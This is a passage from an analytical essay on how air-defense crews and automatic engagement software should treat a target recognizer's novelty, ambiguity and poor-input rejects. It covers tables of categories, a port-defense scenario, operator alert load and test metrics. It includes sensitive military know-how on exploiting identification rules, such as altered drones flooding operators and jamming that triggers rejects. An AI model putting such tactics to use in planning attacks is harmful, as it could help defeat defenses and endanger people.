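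The recognizer also makes a big difference. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* compared a new method with an ordinary confidence threshold, with both set to reject familiar images equally often. On images of aircraft, the new method rejected 375 of the 388 unfamiliar ones that the threshold had accepted with high confidence. A commander who calculated the odds for one recognizer would have to recalculate them after a software update.

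Some recognizers detect novelty so poorly that their rejects would mean almost nothing. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) simulated the patterns that drones' rotors create in reflected 5G phone signals. The recognizer identified familiar types correctly 91 percent of the time, but it scored only 0.557 at telling new drones from familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a racing drone was the only new type, the score was 0.245. The recognizer usually rated the racing drone as more familiar than the types it had trained on, so a novelty reject in that test would have been evidence that the drone was a known type.

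The suspect rule is therefore defensible only for a particular recognizer, in an area where the commander has good reason to think that the recognizer's library includes the friendly types but lacks many of the hostile ones. A commander who adopts the rule should drop it when a new ally or a new friendly drone arrives.

### Getting the reason out of the recognizer

Crews can treat rejects differently only if their software reports which kind it has issued. One way to identify the kind is conformal prediction, which *Classification with Reject Option* applies to a library of two types. For each type, the software measures how strange the new signal would be if it came from that type, and keeps the type if more than, say, 5 percent of past examples were at least as strange.

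If one type survives, the recognizer reports it. If both survive, it issues an ambiguity reject, and if neither does, it issues a novelty reject. For example, suppose 30 percent of past examples were at least as strange as the new signal would be if it came from a 757, and 25 percent were at least as strange as it would be if it came from a C-17. Both types would survive. If the figures were 1 percent and 2 percent, neither would. With a larger library, the surviving types could also be the list of candidates shown to the crew.

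If conditions match those of the past examples, a 5 percent cutoff excludes the correct type for about 5 percent of familiar signals, so the method will wrongly reject at most about that share as novel. But it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar aircraft it will catch. It also doesn't identify poor input, because a weak signal might leave several candidates or none. The software should therefore check the signal's strength and the viewing angle before it tests any types.

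A separate note on the track could give the reason for the reject. Adding categories such as "unknown, novel" would go against the Joint Chiefs of Staff's advice to consider keeping the number of categories small.

### A category and a next step for each reject

If the recognizer reports its reason, crews can respond to each kind of reject differently:

| Recognizer's result | Category it supports | What to do next |
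|---|---|---|
| Poor input | The current one, even if that is pending | Look again from a better angle, or ask another unit for its view |
| Ambiguity among types that only one side flies | The same as for a single named type: suspect or hostile for enemy types, assumed friend for friendly ones | Report all the candidates, and don't spend time separating them unless the choice of weapon depends on it |
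| Ambiguity across sides, or between civil and military types | The current one, usually unknown | Report all the candidates, and check the flight plan, radio and point of origin |
| Novelty | The current one, usually unknown; suspect only where the odds justify it | Send a fighter to look, compare the signal with other rejects, and save it |
| Candidates that conflict with a valid encrypted IFF reply | Friend, while the crew checks | Query again, and confirm that the reply came from this aircraft |

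Both the unknown rule and the no-change rule lose the most information in the second row. If a recognizer can't distinguish between two fighters that only the enemy flies, it has failed to name the type, but its output still gives the crew good evidence of allegiance. The recognizer should still be able to report that the target might be neither fighter.

In the last row, the reject must come with a list of candidates, because a bare reject can't conflict with an IFF reply. If all the candidates are enemy types but the aircraft gives a valid encrypted reply, the reply might have come from a different aircraft, as happened on the Vincennes, the recognizer might be wrong, or an ally might fly the same type. "Friend" is the best label in the meantime because an encrypted reply is hard to fake. But if an aircraft sends an airliner's code and every candidate is a fighter, the crew should not label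 it neutral based on the code alone.

After any reject, the aircraft may be a friend with a broken transponder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say an airspace plan must include procedures to recover aircraft that can't identify themselves. For example, planners could give these pilots a particular route or maneuver to fly, and the air defense crew could look for it while the recognizer tries again.

Grouping novelty rejects can also make them more useful. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan's software sorted two kinds of new drone into separate groups with a score of 0.965, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a pilot inspected one of a dozen similar rejects, the crew would have a good idea of what the other eleven were. The crew still wouldn't know whose they were if both sides used that model.

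The two new drones were easy to separate because one was a small racer with fast rotors and the other had six slow ones. In a separate run, the score fell from 0.92 with two new types to 0.54 with three. The paper's main contribution, a method for generating extra training data, wasn't necessary for grouping, since the recognizer scored 0.970 without it.

Engineers can later add a new group to the library. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) proposes a system that separates unfamiliar drone signals, groups them and learns the groups as new types. A network can lose its ability to recognize old types while it learns new ones, so engineers should retest the whole library after each addition.

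### One track until time runs out

Suppose a missile battery is defending a port and can fire automatically when its orders permit. Its radar detects an object 72 kilometers away, flying straight toward the port at 300 meters per second. It will arrive in four minutes, and the battery's last useful chance to fire comes in three. After 40 seconds, the crew has received no IFF reply and found no matching flight plan. The recognizer has a clear signal but issues a novelty reject.

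The table below shows whether the battery may fire, leaving out self-defense and specific orders:

| Rule | Category | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown | Yes, automatically | No | No |
| No-change | Unknown | Yes, automatically | No | No |
| Suspect | Suspect | Yes, automatically | No | No |
| Operator | Unknown | Only if a person decides to | No | No |

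The unknown and no-change rules give the same result because the crew had already evaluated the track without identifying it. The suspect rule changes the symbol from yellow to red but does not change any permissions.

The red symbol might still persuade a commander to send a fighter sooner, which would be useful. It might also make the crew more willing to relabel the track "hostile", which would let them fire under weapons tight. Before relabeling it, the crew should make sure they have new evidence and aren't counting the same reject twice.

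Under weapons free, the first three rules would let the battery fire after 40 seconds, although it could wait another 140 seconds for better evidence. The commander should therefore set a minimum wait as well as a deadline.

The operator rule provides that wait but needs a default in case nobody answers. If the software keeps holding fire after three minutes, a missile could hit the port. If it fires, the rule has only delayed an attack on an unidentified object. Where the commander's limits depend on the target's identity, Directive 3000.09 would require the default to be holding fire.

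Under weapons tight, no rule lets the battery fire because of the reject. At three minutes, the object is 18 kilometers away and still coming straight in. The crew may now label it hostile if their identification criteria include that behavior, or fire in self-defense if they judge that it is about to attack them or other American forces nearby. In both cases, the justification for firing is the flight path. Under weapons hold, they can also ask higher command for an order to fire. They should ask as soon as the reject arrives, while more than two minutes remain.

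A commander needs more information than the category includes to decide whether the battery should fire. Suppose the object was 30 percent likely to be hostile before the reject. If novelty multiplies the odds by 8, the probability rises to 77 percent, above the final firing threshold of 67 percent in the earlier example with invented costs. But if a fifth of the non-hostile tracks are new allied drones, the probability rises to only 59 percent, and holding fire has the lower expected cost.

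The default should also depend on what the battery is defending. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts defending a critical point, such as a carrier, with defending a wide area, where interceptor pilots start by assuming that an unidentified aircraft might be friendly. A commander could therefore reasonably set different defaults for a crowded port and an empty stretch of desert, even when the same recognizer produces the same reject.

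The battery should stay ready to fire during the wait. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's standard orders include "cease engagement", which stops the firing sequence against a target but lets the unit keep tracking it. An automatic block could work the same way, so the crew could still act on an answer that arrived five seconds before the deadline.

### If operators ignore the alarms

An operator who gets too many calls may stop paying attention to them. The earlier peacetime example supports this concern, since 50 of its 54 novelty rejects were false alarms. Ambiguity and poor input would produce more calls.

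Designers could greatly reduce the number of calls by having the software call the operator only when a reject would affect a decision to fire. If 20 of the 1,000 tracks met every other condition for automatic engagement, the operator would get at most 20 calls, and probably far fewer. The software could record the other rejects without interrupting anyone. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's design interrupts the officer when the software can't classify a vessel, which is manageable with three vessels in view but might not be with 300.

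Rare calls cause a different problem, because the operator may not have been following the track. According to the white paper, its software would relieve the user for most of the operating time, but a skilled person should still be available for the difficult cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide. A call would be more useful if it included the reason for the reject, the remaining candidates, the time left and any evidence that contradicts an attack. Crews would also need practice with calls in which they should hold fire.

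### If an enemy exploits the rule

An enemy who learns that a battery holds fire on unfamiliar objects will try to look unfamiliar. Suppose it alters 40 cheap drones so that the recognizer rejects all of them, and they arrive within four minutes. An operator who needs 15 seconds for each can deal with 16 before they arrive, and the other 24 may get through.

This is a serious objection to a block that never expires. It is weaker if commanders let the battery engage tracks of unknown type for certain behavior, such as a low, fast approach to a defended site from enemy territory, because an attacker can change a drone's radar echo more easily than it can avoid approaching the target. Grouping similar rejects would also help, since the operator could decide about a whole group at once. But a friendly drone with similar rotors could end up in the group, which is the same danger crews face when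 they label a whole formation after identifying one aircraft.

An enemy could exploit the other rules too. Under the unknown rule, the pilot of an aircraft already labeled hostile could jam the radar just enough to cause a poor-input reject. The label would revert to "unknown", and crews under weapons tight could no longer fire at the aircraft. To avoid the suspect rule, an enemy could fly an aircraft type that the library contains, such as a commercial drone that both sides use. The no-change rule is harder to exploit because a reject can't remove a label based on other evidence, though an enemy could still cause rejects to avoid being labeled hostile.

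People also die when a unit holds fire and attackers get through. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with a curve showing that total losses first fall as measures against friendly fire become stricter, but that beyond some point each further restriction lets the enemy kill more people than it saves. Whether a mapping is too cautious therefore depends on losses from both friendly fire and enemy attack.

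### What a test should count

Testers could compare the rules by replaying the same recorded tracks under each one. For each weapons control status, they should count the friendly and civilian aircraft that the defense would have engaged and the attackers that it would have let through. A commander could set a separate limit on each count, much as Albrecht did for recognizers, without having to assign a numerical loss to shooting down an airliner.

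These errors should be rare, so testers would also have to look at the steps that lead to them:

| What to count | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Rejects of each kind, separately for hostile, friendly and neutral tracks | How much a reject should change the odds of hostility |
| Rejects whose reported reason was wrong | Whether crews can rely on the suggested next step |
| Category changes caused by a reject, and how many were correct | Whether rejects are erasing good labels |
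| Unfamiliar aircraft that got a familiar name | Errors that no rule about rejects can correct |
| Rejects still unresolved at the last chance to fire | Whether the next steps are fast enough |
| Calls to operators, and answers before the deadline | Whether operators can keep up |

Even the first of these counts needs a fairly large test. If a recognizer rejected 20 of 50 hostile tracks and 10 of 200 others, the estimated factor would be 8, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 16. If a track was 2 percent likely to be hostile, a reject could raise that probability to anywhere from 8 to 25 percent. That might be precise enough for deciding where to send a fighter, but it's a weak basis for a rule that makes every novel track suspect.

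A replay can't show how operators would react, so testers would also need to run trials with them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Most received right or wrong advice, given with high or low confidence, from an AI or a human analyst. Others were told their team couldn't reach them. No one had an adviser who looked at the aircraft, declined to identify it and explained why. To test the mapping, researchers could give some operators only an "unknown" and others the same reject with its reason, then compare what the two groups do before the deadline.

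Finally, testers should repeat the exercise against a team that knows the rule and tries to exploit it, because reject rates measured on ordinary traffic may be useless once an enemy starts causing rejects deliberately.
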